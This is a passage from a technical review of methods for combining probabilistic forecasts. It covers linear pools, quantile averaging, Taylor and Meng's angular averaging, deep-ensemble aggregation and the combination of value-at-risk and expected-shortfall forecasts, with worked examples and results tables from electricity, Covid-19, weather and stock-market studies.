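Between 2023 and 2025 the median British day-ahead price varied by no more than about £18 per megawatt-hour, while the highest price of the year rose from £260 to £620. Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested forecasts on all 8,759 hours of 2025. One forecast used a neural network that processes the previous day's prices in sequence. Another used a quantile regression forest, which is a large set of decision trees. The forest finds past hours with similar conditions and takes its quantiles from the prices in those hours.

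| | CRPS (£/MWh) | Mean width of 90% interval (£/MWh) | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, 52 hours above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5.59 | 32.5 | 90% | 12% |
| Forest | 5.85 | 36.6 | 92% | 71% |
| Fitted combination of three models | 5.14 | 32.8 | 90% | 65% |

The network and the forest had similar scores overall, with no statistically significant difference in CRPS, but the forest allowed for spikes far better. It keeps past spikes in its distributions, whereas the network learned a smooth upper tail. However, the forest can't forecast a price above the highest one in its training data.

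The last column exaggerates the failure somewhat, because even a perfect forecaster would cover fewer than 90 per cent of hours selected for their high prices. But the forest also had the better quantile score at the 0.95 level over all hours, 1.22 against 1.39.

The combination was a quantile average with weights fitted separately at each level, and it also included a standard statistical benchmark. The forest received more weight than the network at levels up to 0.2 and from 0.9 upwards, and the network received more at the levels in between. An equally weighted quantile average of the network and the forest would have had intervals £34.6 wide, the mean of their widths, but the fitted combination's intervals were narrower. Recalibrating the network's intervals from its recent errors helped much less with price spikes. It moved the bounds by the same amount in every hour, and coverage above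 £200 rose only from 12 to 19 per cent.

*A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) used the same kind of combination on Australian prices, which change every five minutes. Agrawal and O'Sullivan report that the combination had a lower quantile score than any of its component models at every level tested. Neither result shows which of the two equal-weight averages is better, since Agrawal and O'Sullivan did not test a linear pool and the gains came from fitted weights. The results suggest that different parts of the distribution may need different treatment.

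### Averaging along a slanted line

Taylor and Meng proposed angular averaging, which avoids having to choose between the two averages. The linear pool averages the plotted CDFs vertically, and the quantile average does so horizontally. Angular averaging can also average them along a line at any angle in between. The angle θ is measured from the horizontal, so 0° gives the quantile average and 90° the linear pool.

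For example, the CDF of Ana's temperature forecast rises in a straight line from 18 to 22 °C, and Ben's rises from 20 to 28 °C.

The first step is to fix the scale of the plot, because the angle of a line depends on how the axes are drawn and would change if we switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Taylor and Meng scale the horizontal axis to have length 1, like the probability axis. The two forecasts together cover 10 °C, so 10 °C counts as one unit, and a line at 45° falls by 0.1 in probability for each degree Celsius.

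Such a line through a point on Ana's curve, say 21 °C and 0.75, meets Ben's curve at 23.8 °C and 0.47. It crosses each curve only once because it slopes down and a CDF never falls. The midpoint of the two crossings is 22.4 °C and 0.61, so the combined forecast gives a 61 per cent chance of a high of at most 22.4 °C. At the same temperature, the quantile average gives 56 per cent and the linear pool 65 per cent. Repeating this for many parallel lines traces out the combined CDF.

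In general, on the scaled plot each line is y = −tan θ (x − c), where c is the point at which the line meets the horizontal axis. If it crosses forecaster i's CDF at xᵢ(c), the combined CDF is

$$F_\theta\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i(c)\right)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\bigl(x_i(c)\bigr)$$

The left side averages values and the right side averages probabilities, so the method does both at once. The crossing points usually have no closed formula. Taylor and Meng computed them for 1,001 lines and joined the resulting midpoints with straight segments.

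When the quantiles are known, the same forecast can be computed without finding crossing points. The method adds u/tan θ to every forecaster's quantile at each level u, combines the stretched distributions with a linear pool, and subtracts u/tan θ from the quantiles of the result. At 45° the first step adds 10u °C to each quantile, so Ana's forecast becomes uniform from 18 to 32 °C and Ben's from 20 to 38 °C. The pool of these two has a 0.95 quantile of 36.2 °C, and subtracting 9.5 °C gives 26.7 °C.

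| Angle | Variance | Central 50% interval (°C) | 0.95 quantile (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (quantile average) | 3.0 | 20.5 to 23.5 | 24.7 |
| 45° | 5.0 | 20.3 to 23.2 | 26.7 |
| 80° | 6.6 | 20.1 to 23.6 | 27.1 |
| 90° (linear pool) | 7.3 | 20.0 to 24.0 | 27.2 |

As the angle increases, the tails change long before the middle does. At 45°, the 0.95 quantile has moved four-fifths of the way to the linear pool's, but the central interval is still about as narrow as the quantile average's. Taylor and Meng found something similar when they combined two well-separated normal forecasts. The angular average had a single peak until the angle exceeded about 85°.

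Flat stretches in a CDF, like the one in Cleo's, make quantile averaging unstable. Angular averaging also handles these, because a slanted line still crosses the curve only once.

### What Taylor and Meng proved

Like the two averages it lies between, angular averaging gives a forecast whose mean is the average of the forecasters' means. Changing the angle therefore affects only the width and shape of the forecast. Its CRPS is never worse than the average of the forecasters' CRPS values. The results for the mean and the CRPS hold for any weights.

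For any set of forecasts and any weights, the variance is also lower than the linear pool's with the same weights. The comparison with the quantile average needs stronger assumptions. Taylor and Meng prove that the variance rises steadily with the angle if all the forecasts have the same scale and come from one symmetric, single-peaked location-scale family. They note that the ordering may not hold generally. Ana's and Ben's forecasts have different scales, but the variances in the table happen to rise with the angle anyway.

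Under those assumptions, a forecaster can find a suitable angle directly from past data. The best angle is 0° if even the quantile average has been too wide, and 90° if even the linear pool has been too narrow. Otherwise, some angle between them gives the right variance. This last case applies to Fay and Gus when each reports a variance between 1 and 1.5 for an error whose variance is 2.

In their tests, Taylor and Meng instead chose the angle by its score. At each forecast date they tried every whole number of degrees from 0 to 90 and kept the one with the lowest average penalty on past forecasts. With enough data this can't do worse than either of the two averages, because both are among the candidates, but with little data it can, because the angle that scored best on past forecasts may not suit future ones.

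The scaling of the axis can also cause problems, because it changes the effect of a given angle. Yu and colleagues give an example with 26 forecasts of national Covid-19 deaths, in which one outlying forecast stretched the axis to several million deaths while the others all lay below about 100,000. On that scale, a line at 45° is almost horizontal over the range that matters, and only angles close to 90° give results much different from the quantile average. The same angle can then give a quite different combination a week later, when the outlier has gone.

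Their remedy uses the linear pool to define the candidate lines. Each line runs from the pool's lowest possible value, at height 1, to a point on the pool's CDF. The top of the curve gives a horizontal line, the bottom gives a vertical one, and 99 points between them give the intermediate slopes. These slopes adjust automatically when the units change, and a single outlier affects them much less.

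### The Nord Pool test

Taylor and Meng used six years of Nord Pool's day-ahead prices, starting in January 2013, and treated each hour of the day as a separate series. They used the first two years for fitting and tested the combinations on the remaining four, giving 1,460 forecasts for each hour.

They combined up to four models. Model 1 used the prices at the same hour over the previous 28 days as its distribution. Model 2 was a regression much like Weron's, with a spread taken from its latest 28 errors. Model 3 had a simpler equation for the price but let the volatility change over time, and model 4 combined model 2's regression with changing volatility. The CRPS below is in hundredths of a euro per megawatt-hour.

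| | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 to 3 | Models 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 187.1 | 178.9 | 173.1 |
| Quantile average | 191.6 | 181.1 | 174.9 |
| Angular average | 186.0 | 177.7 | 172.2 |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 176.4 | 171.9 | 169.8 |
| Quantile average, fitted weights | 177.9 | 171.4 | 170.0 |
| Angular average, fitted weights | 175.6 | 170.7 | 169.4 |
| Best single model included | 182.4 | 182.4 | 172.8 |

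With equal weights, the angular average ranked first, the linear pool second and the quantile average last in every column. For the three-model combinations, Taylor and Meng tested each of the 24 hourly series for significance at the 5 per cent level. The angular average was significantly better than the linear pool in 16 series and significantly better than the quantile average in 22, and it was never significantly worse than either. The linear pool was significantly better than the quantile average in 7 series and significantly worse in none. The 24 series share the same days and models, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

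In the first column, model 1 was very poor, with a CRPS of 267.1. Giving it half the weight made every combination worse than model 2 alone, whatever the angle.

Taylor and Meng made each model's weight inversely proportional to its past CRPS raised to a power, and chose the power from past data. Like the angle, this adds a single parameter, but in the three-model case it lowered the linear pool's CRPS by about 4 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for the angle.

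Weighting also narrowed the gap between the two averages, because it moved both towards the best model's forecast. With three models, the quantile average even overtook the linear pool, and was significantly better in two hourly series and worse in none. The angular average still had the lowest score, but it significantly beat the weighted quantile average in only 4 series, while it significantly beat the weighted linear pool in 15.

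Another correction, the beta-transformed linear pool, adjusts the pool's probabilities after the averaging. It did as well as the weighted angular average on these prices.

### Angular averaging on deaths and economic surveys

Taylor and Meng also tried the method on the Covid-19 forecasts and the economic surveys, which have far shorter records. The table shows the percentage by which the angular average, with equal weights and a fitted angle, improved on the linear pool and on the better of the two averages for those data.

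| | Gain over the linear pool | Gain over the better average |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices, models 1 to 3 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Covid-19 deaths, average of 52 series | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Covid-19 deaths, national series | 4.8% | −0.7% |
| US growth | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| US inflation | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Euro-area growth | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Euro-area inflation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Euro-area unemployment | −0.9% | −0.9% |

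For euro-area growth and inflation, the best angle on past data was 90° at almost every date, so the method reproduced the linear pool. For unemployment, it was exactly 0° or 90° at about three-quarters of the dates, and the combination did worse than the linear pool. The fitted angle for US growth stayed near 75° after a few early dates, while the angle for US inflation rose from 0° to about 50°. An angle that jumps between extremes or drifts for decades suggests there are too few outcomes to estimate it reliably.

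On the Covid-19 data, a fixed angle of 67.5° for every series and week gave an average gain over the linear pool of 1.4 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for a fitted angle. Its score on the national series was 898.9, almost the same as the quantile average's 897.3. Taylor and Meng suggest this angle for someone who moderately prefers the linear pool, and 45° for someone with no preference, but the average gain at 45° was only 0.2 per cent. They tried several fixed angles, so the best one's lead is probably partly luck. The median combination, which needs no angle, gained 1.9 per cent. With an odd number of forecasts, it gives the same result at every angle.

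Yu and colleagues repeated the test with their improved choice of slopes, scoring only the second half of the period. The angular average scored 2.2 per cent better than the linear pool, a larger improvement than before, though part of the increase may be due to scoring only the later weeks. As with Ana's and Ben's forecasts at 45°, the middle 50 per cent of the angular average was as narrow as the quantile average's, at about 116 deaths against 117. Its 95 per cent interval was 492 deaths wide, compared with 377 for the quantile average and 706 for the linear pool.

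They then let the angle change within a single forecast. In what they call radial averaging, the lines fan out from one, two or three points instead of running parallel, so a combination can average probabilities in the middle of the distribution and quantiles in the tails, or the reverse. Even with three points, fixing one determines the other two. This suits forecasts such as those of Covid-19 deaths, for which the linear pool was better at the central quantiles and the quantile average at the highest ones.

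Radial averaging improved on the linear pool by 4.0 per cent, nearly twice the improvement from the angular average, and had the narrowest 95 per cent intervals, at 369 deaths. It did badly in a few states, which Yu and colleagues trace to rare, extreme forecasts from a single team. They suggest trimming such forecasts before averaging. These data had prompted the method's design, and they tested it on no others, although they chose its form from the first half of the period.

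### What one per cent is worth

Because the CRPS penalises errors in width only lightly, even a 1 per cent gain in CRPS can come with noticeably better intervals. In all three of Taylor and Meng's applications, the angular average did especially well in the tails.

The mean of the combined forecast is the same at every angle, so the choice of angle makes no difference to someone who uses only the mean. Uniejewski cites Hong's estimate that cutting the errors of short-term demand and price forecasts by 1 per cent saves a utility with a peak load of one gigawatt about $600,000 a year. That estimate is of limited use in judging the value of a better angle, because it refers to errors in single-number forecasts, which the angle affects little or not at all.

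Decisions that depend on quantiles are a better test. Nitka and Weron simulated a company with a battery that buys electricity in a cheap hour and sells it in an expensive one, using quantiles of the forecast to set its bid prices. They combined forecasts from neural networks and statistical models for the German market and evaluated them on 554 days in 2019 and 2020. Weights fitted separately at each quantile level gave significantly better CRPS than equal weights, but not higher profits. The result does not apply directly to the choice of angle, because they varied only the weights, but it shows that a significant improvement in CRPS may not increase a trader's profits.

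The main obstacle to using the angle is the data needed to estimate it, since the computation takes little time. Yu and colleagues needed about 38 minutes on an ordinary computer to produce angular averages at every candidate angle for some 17,500 sets of forecasts. With four years of daily prices, the angle brought a small gain that held up in most hours of the day, but the weights brought a larger one and should take priority. With 22 annual outcomes, the angle either brought no gain or made the forecasts worse, and a forecaster with such a short record would do better to fix the angle in advance or use the median.

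## Ensembles of neural networks

Taylor and Meng combined electricity models that differed by design, so it was impossible to tell how much of the models' disagreement was noise. Neural networks allow a cleaner test because the same network, trained many times on the same data, gives a slightly different forecast each time.

A neural network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training starts from random values and improves them step by step on small batches of past cases, taken in random order. A second run starts from different values, uses the cases in a different order and produces a different predictive distribution for the same case. Machine-learning researchers call a set of such runs a deep ensemble. In *Deep interpretable ensembles*, Kook, Götschi and colleagues (2026) attribute the differences between runs entirely to the random start and the randomness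 of the training steps.

Unlike Fay and Gus, the two sales forecasters, the runs all have the same information. They also don't represent different possible futures, so the differences between them are noise, and Howerton and colleagues' principle of averaging noise away favours the quantile average.

Many machine-learning researchers treat disagreement among an ensemble's networks as information. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the usual way of splitting a deep ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. The average of the networks' variances represents randomness in the outcome, and the variance of their means represents uncertainty about the model. The two add up to the linear pool's variance. The argument for keeping the second part is that networks tend to disagree where past cases are scarce, which is also where their shared errors are likely to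 be large. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, pools networks that differ only in their random seeds and credits the pool's advantage over single networks to this model uncertainty, though a quantile average would usually beat a single network too.

### How much the noise matters

Suppose a network's mean has an average squared error of 1, of which 0.05 is training noise that varies independently from run to run. Averaging many runs removes this noise, so the combined forecast should have a variance of 0.95. The linear pool adds the variance between the networks' means, 0.05, to the average variance the networks predict.

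| Variance each network reports | Coverage of one network's 90% interval | Variance, quantile average | Variance, linear pool | Right variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 89% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 88% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 83% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

When the runs disagree so little, which average is better depends almost entirely on how confident the single networks are. The quantile average is better if they are calibrated, and the pool is better if they are even slightly overconfident. In every row, averaging lowers the CRPS by 2.5 to 3 per cent relative to a single network, but the choice of average changes it by about 0.2 per cent at most.

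### Three kinds of output, five ways to combine them

Benedikt Schulz and Sebastian Lerch compared the methods in the 2022 version of *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*. They used three types of network:

- A normal-output network gives the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. For wind gusts, which can't be negative, they used a logistic distribution cut off at zero.
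- A quantile network gives the coefficients of a smooth curve, which serves as the quantile function.
- A histogram network gives a probability for each of a fixed set of bins.

Programmers often average the networks' outputs. For normal distributions and quantile curves this produces the quantile average, but for histograms it produces the linear pool, so the type of network can determine the method without anyone having considered it. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021), an earlier comparison by Schulz and Lerch, averaged quantiles even for histograms, because averaging the bin probabilities was known to give underconfident forecasts. Quantile averaging also smooths histograms by giving them finer bins than any single network has, because each network's quantile function bends at different probability levels and the average bends at all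 of them.

Besides the linear pool and the plain quantile average, Schulz and Lerch tried quantile averages with a fitted shift a, a fitted scale c, or both:

$$F^{-1}(u)=a+\frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i^{-1}(u)$$

With a = 0 and c = 1, this is the plain quantile average. They chose the a and c that gave the lowest CRPS on validation data, cases held back from training. Only the scale can change the width, but it also moves the centre because it multiplies every quantile. For Dan's and Eve's disease forecasts, a scale of 1.1 raises the quantile average's standard deviation from 7.5 to 8.25 cases and its mean from 110 to 121, so a shift of −11 is needed to bring the mean back to 110.

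### Simulated data

Schulz and Lerch first generated artificial data. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure how much of the gap between the average network and a perfect forecast each method closed. In each simulation they trained 40 networks of each type on 6,000 cases, and they repeated this 50 times. They deliberately left the networks untuned so that some forecasts would be poor.

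In one scenario the outcome was a linear function of five inputs plus normal noise. The normal-output networks were close to calibrated. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5 per cent of their gap to the perfect forecast, and the linear pool at most 2.5 per cent. Fitting a shift or scale made the quantile average worse. The histogram networks' forecasts were far too wide, with intervals more than twice as long as the perfect forecast's. The linear pool and the plain quantile average scored about the same for these networks, and neither corrected the width. Adding a fitted scale below 1 to the quantile average corrected it and gave by far the best scores.

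Sampling may explain part of the pool's poor result for the normal-output networks. Schulz and Lerch represented that pool by 1,000 random draws. Scoring such a sample as if it were the whole forecast raises a calibrated forecast's CRPS by about 0.1 per cent on average. If the average network is only 1 per cent worse than the perfect forecast, this increase equals a tenth of the gap between them. The histogram networks' pool needs no sampling, so it avoids this increase.

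In another scenario the outcome followed a curved function with skewed noise, which a normal distribution can't match. For the normal-output networks, the linear pool beat every quantile average, although its intervals were the widest and their coverage was further from the stated level. One possible reason is that the noise was small compared with the curve, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 against a span of some 40 units. Errors in fitting the curve would then matter a great deal, and the runs may have disagreed most where those errors were largest. The pool was about level with the quantile averages for the quantile networks and worse for the histogram networks.

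### Wind gusts over Germany

Weather services run a physical model of the atmosphere several times with slightly different starting conditions. Schulz and Lerch trained neural networks to turn the resulting forecasts, which have systematic errors, into better predictive distributions of wind gusts. They trained 100 networks of each type for each of four forecast horizons, up to 18 hours ahead, and combined random subsets of 2 to 40 networks.

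For the normal-type and quantile networks, the linear pool lowered the CRPS by at most 1.6 per cent compared with the average network. All four quantile averages lowered it more, and the two with a fitted shift lowered it most. The order was the same for the histogram networks, where fitting both the shift and the scale was clearly best.

For the normal-type networks, the pool had the widest intervals, followed by the quantile average with both parameters fitted, the plain quantile average, and the quantile average with only the scale fitted. Every method raised coverage, and the scale-only version stayed closest to the stated level.

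The two methods with a fitted shift had the best scores but also the largest biases. The shift was fitted on the validation data, and gusts were somewhat weaker in the test data, so it corrected for conditions that had changed. The same could happen with any correction fitted on one period and used in another.

### Twelve data sets

The 2022 version of *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* concluded that averaging quantiles was often better. The journal version, which Schulz and Lerch published with Lutz Köhler in 2026, is more cautious. It covers the wind data, the two simulated scenarios and nine standard benchmark data sets of 308 to about 379,000 cases. It also adds six other ways to make an ensemble. One, bagging, trains each network on a different random resample of the data. Others train a single network and vary it at random when it makes predictions, for example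 by switching off some of its units.

Without fitted parameters, the linear pool and the quantile average each had the better CRPS in about half of the cases for normal-output and quantile networks. For histogram networks, the quantile average was better in about three-quarters of cases. It was also better more often on larger data sets and when a single trained network supplied the whole ensemble. The pool dominated on two data sets, proteins and wine. Size alone doesn't explain these two results, since the protein data set is the second largest of the twelve.

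The calibration of the individual networks explains the results better. Schulz and colleagues ranked the methods by CRPS and related the ranking to the networks' coverage and the variance of their PIT values. The pool did best where the networks were overconfident, and the quantile averages did best where they were calibrated or underconfident. The size of the disagreement between the networks' means predicted, up to a point, how much averaging would improve on the individual networks, but it did not predict which method would do best.

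Two cases show how far overconfidence has to go before the pool is the better choice.

| | Kin8nm (8,192 cases) | Boston (506 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| How the ensemble was made | one Bayesian network, sampled repeatedly | bagging |
| Normal-output networks alone | overconfident | strongly overconfident |
| Their linear pool | underconfident | calibrated |
| Their quantile average | calibrated | still overconfident |
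| Better CRPS | quantile average | linear pool |

This matches the rule from Fay's and Gus's forecasts that the pool suits forecasters who are more overconfident than those the quantile average suits. Networks trained on a few hundred cases easily become overconfident, because they fit the noise in those cases as well as the pattern.

The quantile average with a fitted shift and scale performed best most often overall, but its results varied more. On Kin8nm, the fitted versions produced both the best and some of the worst results over 20 random splits of the data. The Boston validation sets held only 91 cases on average, which is little data for estimating even two parameters.

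Pooling may also have done slightly better than it appears from these counts, because the pools of normal-output and quantile networks again came from 1,000 random draws.

### How many networks to train

Averaging n runs removes a share 1 − 1/n of the training noise, which is half with two networks, 88 per cent with eight and 95 per cent with twenty. The results on the twelve data sets were close to this. Two networks gave almost half of the achievable improvement in CRPS and eight gave about 90 per cent, after which each additional pair added only one or two percentage points. Schulz and colleagues recommend about ten networks.

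The disagreement grows with n by the same factor, so the linear pool's intervals widened as the ensemble grew to ten networks and hardly changed after that. The plain quantile average's intervals are always as wide as the average network's. A pool of two networks is therefore closer to the quantile average than a pool of ten. If an ensemble is already too wide, adding networks makes the pool's intervals worse even while its score improves.

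### Other tasks

The closest comparison on another task is *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (2022), which combined four networks to forecast German day-ahead prices on 554 days. One set of networks output normal distributions, and another output Johnson's SU distributions, which can be skewed and have heavy tails. The last two columns count the hours of the day, out of 24, for which a test found the interval's coverage compatible with its stated level.

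| | CRPS | Hours passed, 50% interval | Hours passed, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, linear pool | 1.351 | 2 | 6 |
| Normal, quantile average | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Johnson's SU, linear pool | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| Johnson's SU, quantile average | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

The scores differ by less than half a per cent, but the quantile average's intervals were far more reliable. The pool's intervals were almost certainly too wide, because narrower ones passed the coverage test. But coverage alone is a poor guide, because a crude benchmark that copied the prices of the previous day or week passed the test for 21 and 23 hours despite a CRPS of 3.585.

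A separate automated search had chosen the size and inputs of each of these four networks, so they differed in more than their training noise. The CRPS of single networks varied by as much as 10 per cent.

Kook and colleagues' 2026 study includes medical and other data that combine images or text with tables. They compare the linear pool with a method that keeps the shape of the networks' forecasts. At each value, this method converts every network's probability into a position on a common scale, such as the number of standard deviations from the mean, and averages the positions. For normal forecasts with equal standard deviations, the result is the same as the quantile average. For Dan's and Eve's forecasts, it is a normal distribution with a mean of 113 and a standard deviation of 6.7, a little narrower than the quantile average. They found that this method was about as accurate and well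 calibrated as the linear pool, and conclude that the pool's more flexible shape does not seem necessary for better predictions.

When a network classifies images or text, there are no quantiles to average, and the usual alternative to the linear pool is the logarithmic pool. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a family of averages that contains both pools. They proved that only these two and the averages between them always improve on the individual networks' typical log score, and found that the best member of the family depends on the situation.

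## Financial risk: combining single quantiles, expectiles and shortfalls

A bank that holds shares needs to know how much it could lose on a bad day, which depends only on the lower tail of tomorrow's return distribution. Its risk managers often reduce that tail to one or two numbers. If several models forecast the same risk measure, the bank can average those forecasts without combining whole distributions. This is equivalent to averaging quantiles for most risk measures, but not all.

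### Three measures of a bad day

Value at risk (VaR) is a low quantile of the return. If the VaR at the 2.5 per cent level is −2 per cent, the return should fall below −2 per cent on one day in forty. VaR does not depend on how far below it the return falls, but expected shortfall does, because it is the average return on those worst days. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, note that the 2.5 per cent shortfall came into wide use after Basel III, an international agreement on bank regulation. When two portfolios are merged, the expected shortfall is never a larger loss than the sum of the separate shortfalls, but VaR can be a larger loss than the sum of the separate VaRs.

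The expectile at level τ is the value e that balances the average distances of the return Y above and below it:

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-e)_+\bigr]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(e-Y)_+\bigr]$$

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. At level 0.1, distances below e count nine times as much as distances above it. The 2.5 per cent quantile of a normal distribution equals its expectile at a level of about 0.0048.

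The quantile score is used to evaluate VaR forecasts. For expectiles, the penalty is the squared error, multiplied by τ if the outcome is above the forecast and by 1 − τ if it is below. Expected shortfall has no such score of its own. If the same forecast minimises the expected penalty under two distributions, it must also minimise it under their equally weighted linear pool, because the pool's expected penalty is the average of the two. Expected shortfall can violate this condition. Suppose model A gives a 50 per cent chance of a 5 per cent loss, and model B a 5 per cent chance of a 10 per cent loss, with no change otherwise. The average return over the worst tenth of outcomes is −5 per cent under both models, but −6.25 per cent under their pool.

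Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that one can score VaR and expected shortfall together. Write v and s for the two forecasts as positive losses, L for the day's loss and α for the level. The joint score that Taylor and Wang use for fitting is, up to a constant,

$$\ln s+\frac{1}{s}\Bigl(v+\frac{(L-v)_+}{\alpha}\Bigr)$$

The expected value of the bracket is smallest when v is the true VaR, and this minimum is the true shortfall. The expected value of the whole expression is smallest when v is the true VaR and s is the true shortfall.

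At the 2.5 per cent level, with a VaR forecast of 2 per cent and an expected shortfall forecast of 2.5 per cent, the joint score is 1.7 on any day when the loss is below 2 per cent, but 33.7 on a day with a 4 per cent loss. A few days with large losses therefore decide most comparisons. In 1,800 days, about seven years of trading, losses should exceed a correct VaR forecast on only about 45 days.

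The quantile and expectile penalties are convex, so an averaged forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. This is not always true of this joint score. On a day without a large loss, a forecaster with a quantile of 2 per cent and a shortfall of 2.2 per cent scores 1.70, and one with 4 and 8 per cent scores 2.58. The average of the two scores is 2.14, but the averaged forecasts, 3 and 5.1 per cent, score worse, at 2.22.

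### Merging the numbers or merging the distributions

Suppose Dan's and Eve's normal forecasts, with means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5, now describe the value of a portfolio in millions of euros.

| | Dan | Eve | Average of the two numbers | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 83.6 | 111.8 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | 79.4 | 109.7 | 94.5 | 82.5 |

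Dan's forecast makes up half of the pool and accounts for nearly all of its worst outcomes. The pool's worst 5 per cent is therefore Dan's worst 10 per cent, and Eve's forecast barely affects it.

Averaging the quantiles gives the quantile of the quantile average by definition. The same is true of expected shortfall, because it is an average of quantiles:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

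A bank that averages its models' VaRs and shortfalls gets the VaR and shortfall of the quantile average, without needing the rest of any model's distribution. But the linear pool's VaR and shortfall depend on the models' whole lower tails.

Averaging expectiles gives the expectile of the quantile average only in special cases. It does so within a location-scale family, where every expectile is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. But suppose one model gives a 10 per cent chance of a 10 per cent loss and another a 50 per cent chance of a 2 per cent loss, with no change otherwise. Their expectiles at level 0.1 are −5 and −1.8 per cent, which average −3.4 per cent, whereas the quantile average's expectile is −3.2 per cent and the linear pool's is −3.6 per cent.

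The pool's shortfall is never milder than the average of the models' shortfalls. Together, the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes from each model make up 2.5 per cent of the pool, and their mean is the average shortfall. The pool's own worst 2.5 per cent must be at least as bad. Taylor and Wang extend this result to VaR, but the pool's VaR can be milder than the average. If 49 models issue normal forecasts with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and a fiftieth has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the average VaR at the 2.5 per cent level is −2.70 per cent and the pool's is −2.14 per cent.

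### Different weights at different levels

As with electricity prices, each quantile level can have its own weights, which helps when a model forecasts typical days well but bad days poorly. In 1998 James Taylor and Derek Bunn studied choosing these weights by quantile regression, which fits them to past data, as quantile regression averaging does, and adds a constant to the weighted sum.

The constant ensures that about the right share of past outcomes fall below the fitted quantile, even if every forecaster was overconfident in the same way. Equal weights can't correct such a shared error. Dropping the constant and requiring the weights to sum to one makes the estimates steadier, but the share of past outcomes below the fitted quantile may then be wrong.

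*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* compares increasingly detailed weights for six models that each forecast 99 quantiles. One version has a weight for each model (6 in total), another has a weight for each model and level (594), and a third uses every quantile of every model to forecast each level (58,806). A neural network can also vary the weights from case to case. On 34 benchmark data sets, more flexible weights generally gave better scores, especially where the inputs explained much of the outcome. Quantile regression averaging was up to 50 per cent worse than the most flexible method on some data sets and clearly better on none. The equally weighted quantile average usually gave intervals that were too wide. The comparison does not include a linear pool.

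Economists rarely have so much data. In *Quantile combination* (2024), a later version of their study of US growth, Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan combined nine quantile regressions, each with a different leading indicator. One quarter ahead, the combination's CRPS was 59 per cent lower than that of an equally weighted linear pool, though the pool combined ordinary linear models instead of the quantile regressions.

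The weights were sensitive to the growth figures used for scoring. At the 10 per cent quantile, consumer sentiment had a final weight of 9 per cent when the researchers scored forecasts against the second official estimate of growth, and 79 per cent when they used the latest revised figures. One possible cause is the weighting formula, which as printed adds up the reciprocals of past scores, so a single quarter in which a forecast lands almost exactly on the outcome could dominate the total. The researchers left out quantile levels below 10 and above 90 per cent because so few outcomes fall there.

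Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026), in *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, combined a quantile model of monthly oil prices with a model of changing volatility. At the 10 per cent quantile, giving all the weight to the quantile model would have been best at 7 of 12 horizons. At the 90 per cent quantile, the best weight in hindsight was near one half at horizons beyond four months.

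Re-optimising such weights every month gave mixed results. With an index of economic uncertainty as a predictor, these weights improved the score at the 10 per cent quantile by 21 per cent relative to the volatility model, compared with 14 per cent for equal weights. But at the 90 per cent quantile they scored 5 per cent worse than the volatility model, compared with 1 per cent worse for equal weights. Bjørnland and colleagues suspect that the optimisation fitted noise in the upper tail.

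### When quantiles cross

Using separate weights for each quantile level can also produce impossible forecasts. Suppose model A's quantiles at the 2.5 and 5 per cent levels are −2.9 and −2.2 per cent, and model B's are −2.0 and −1.7. If the fitted weights put everything on B at the lower level and everything on A at the higher one, the combined quantiles are −2.0 and −2.2, so the 2.5 per cent quantile is above the 5 per cent quantile. This can't happen when each model has the same non-negative weight at every level.

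Sorting the quantiles solves the problem and never worsens the total quantile score. Whatever the outcome, swapping two crossed quantiles lowers the total by the difference between the levels times the difference between the values, which here is 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* proves that sorting never worsens the total, however many levels cross, and that the same is true of replacing crossed quantiles by their average. In its experiments, the gains from such corrections were small compared with those from the choice of weights.

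Expected shortfall has to lie below VaR, and weighting the two separately can break this rule too. If A's VaR and shortfall are −3 and −3.5 per cent and B's are −2 and −2.6, taking the VaR from A and the shortfall from B gives a VaR of −3 and a shortfall of only −2.6. This can be avoided by combining the VaRs, combining the gaps between VaR and shortfall, and subtracting the combined gap from the combined VaR. With A's VaR and B's gap of 0.6, the shortfall is −3.6.

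### Ninety models of stock-market risk

Taylor and Wang compared 19 ways of combining forecasts of the 2.5 per cent VaR and shortfall for six stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the FTSE 100. Their 90 models ranged from the quantiles of recent returns to models of changing volatility and models that predict the quantile directly. Nine of them estimated VaR and shortfall from expectiles. Each index had 5,400 daily observations ending in May 2022. Taylor and Wang fitted the models on the first 1,800 days and the combinations on the next 1,800, then rolled both windows forward to test the forecasts on the last 1,800.

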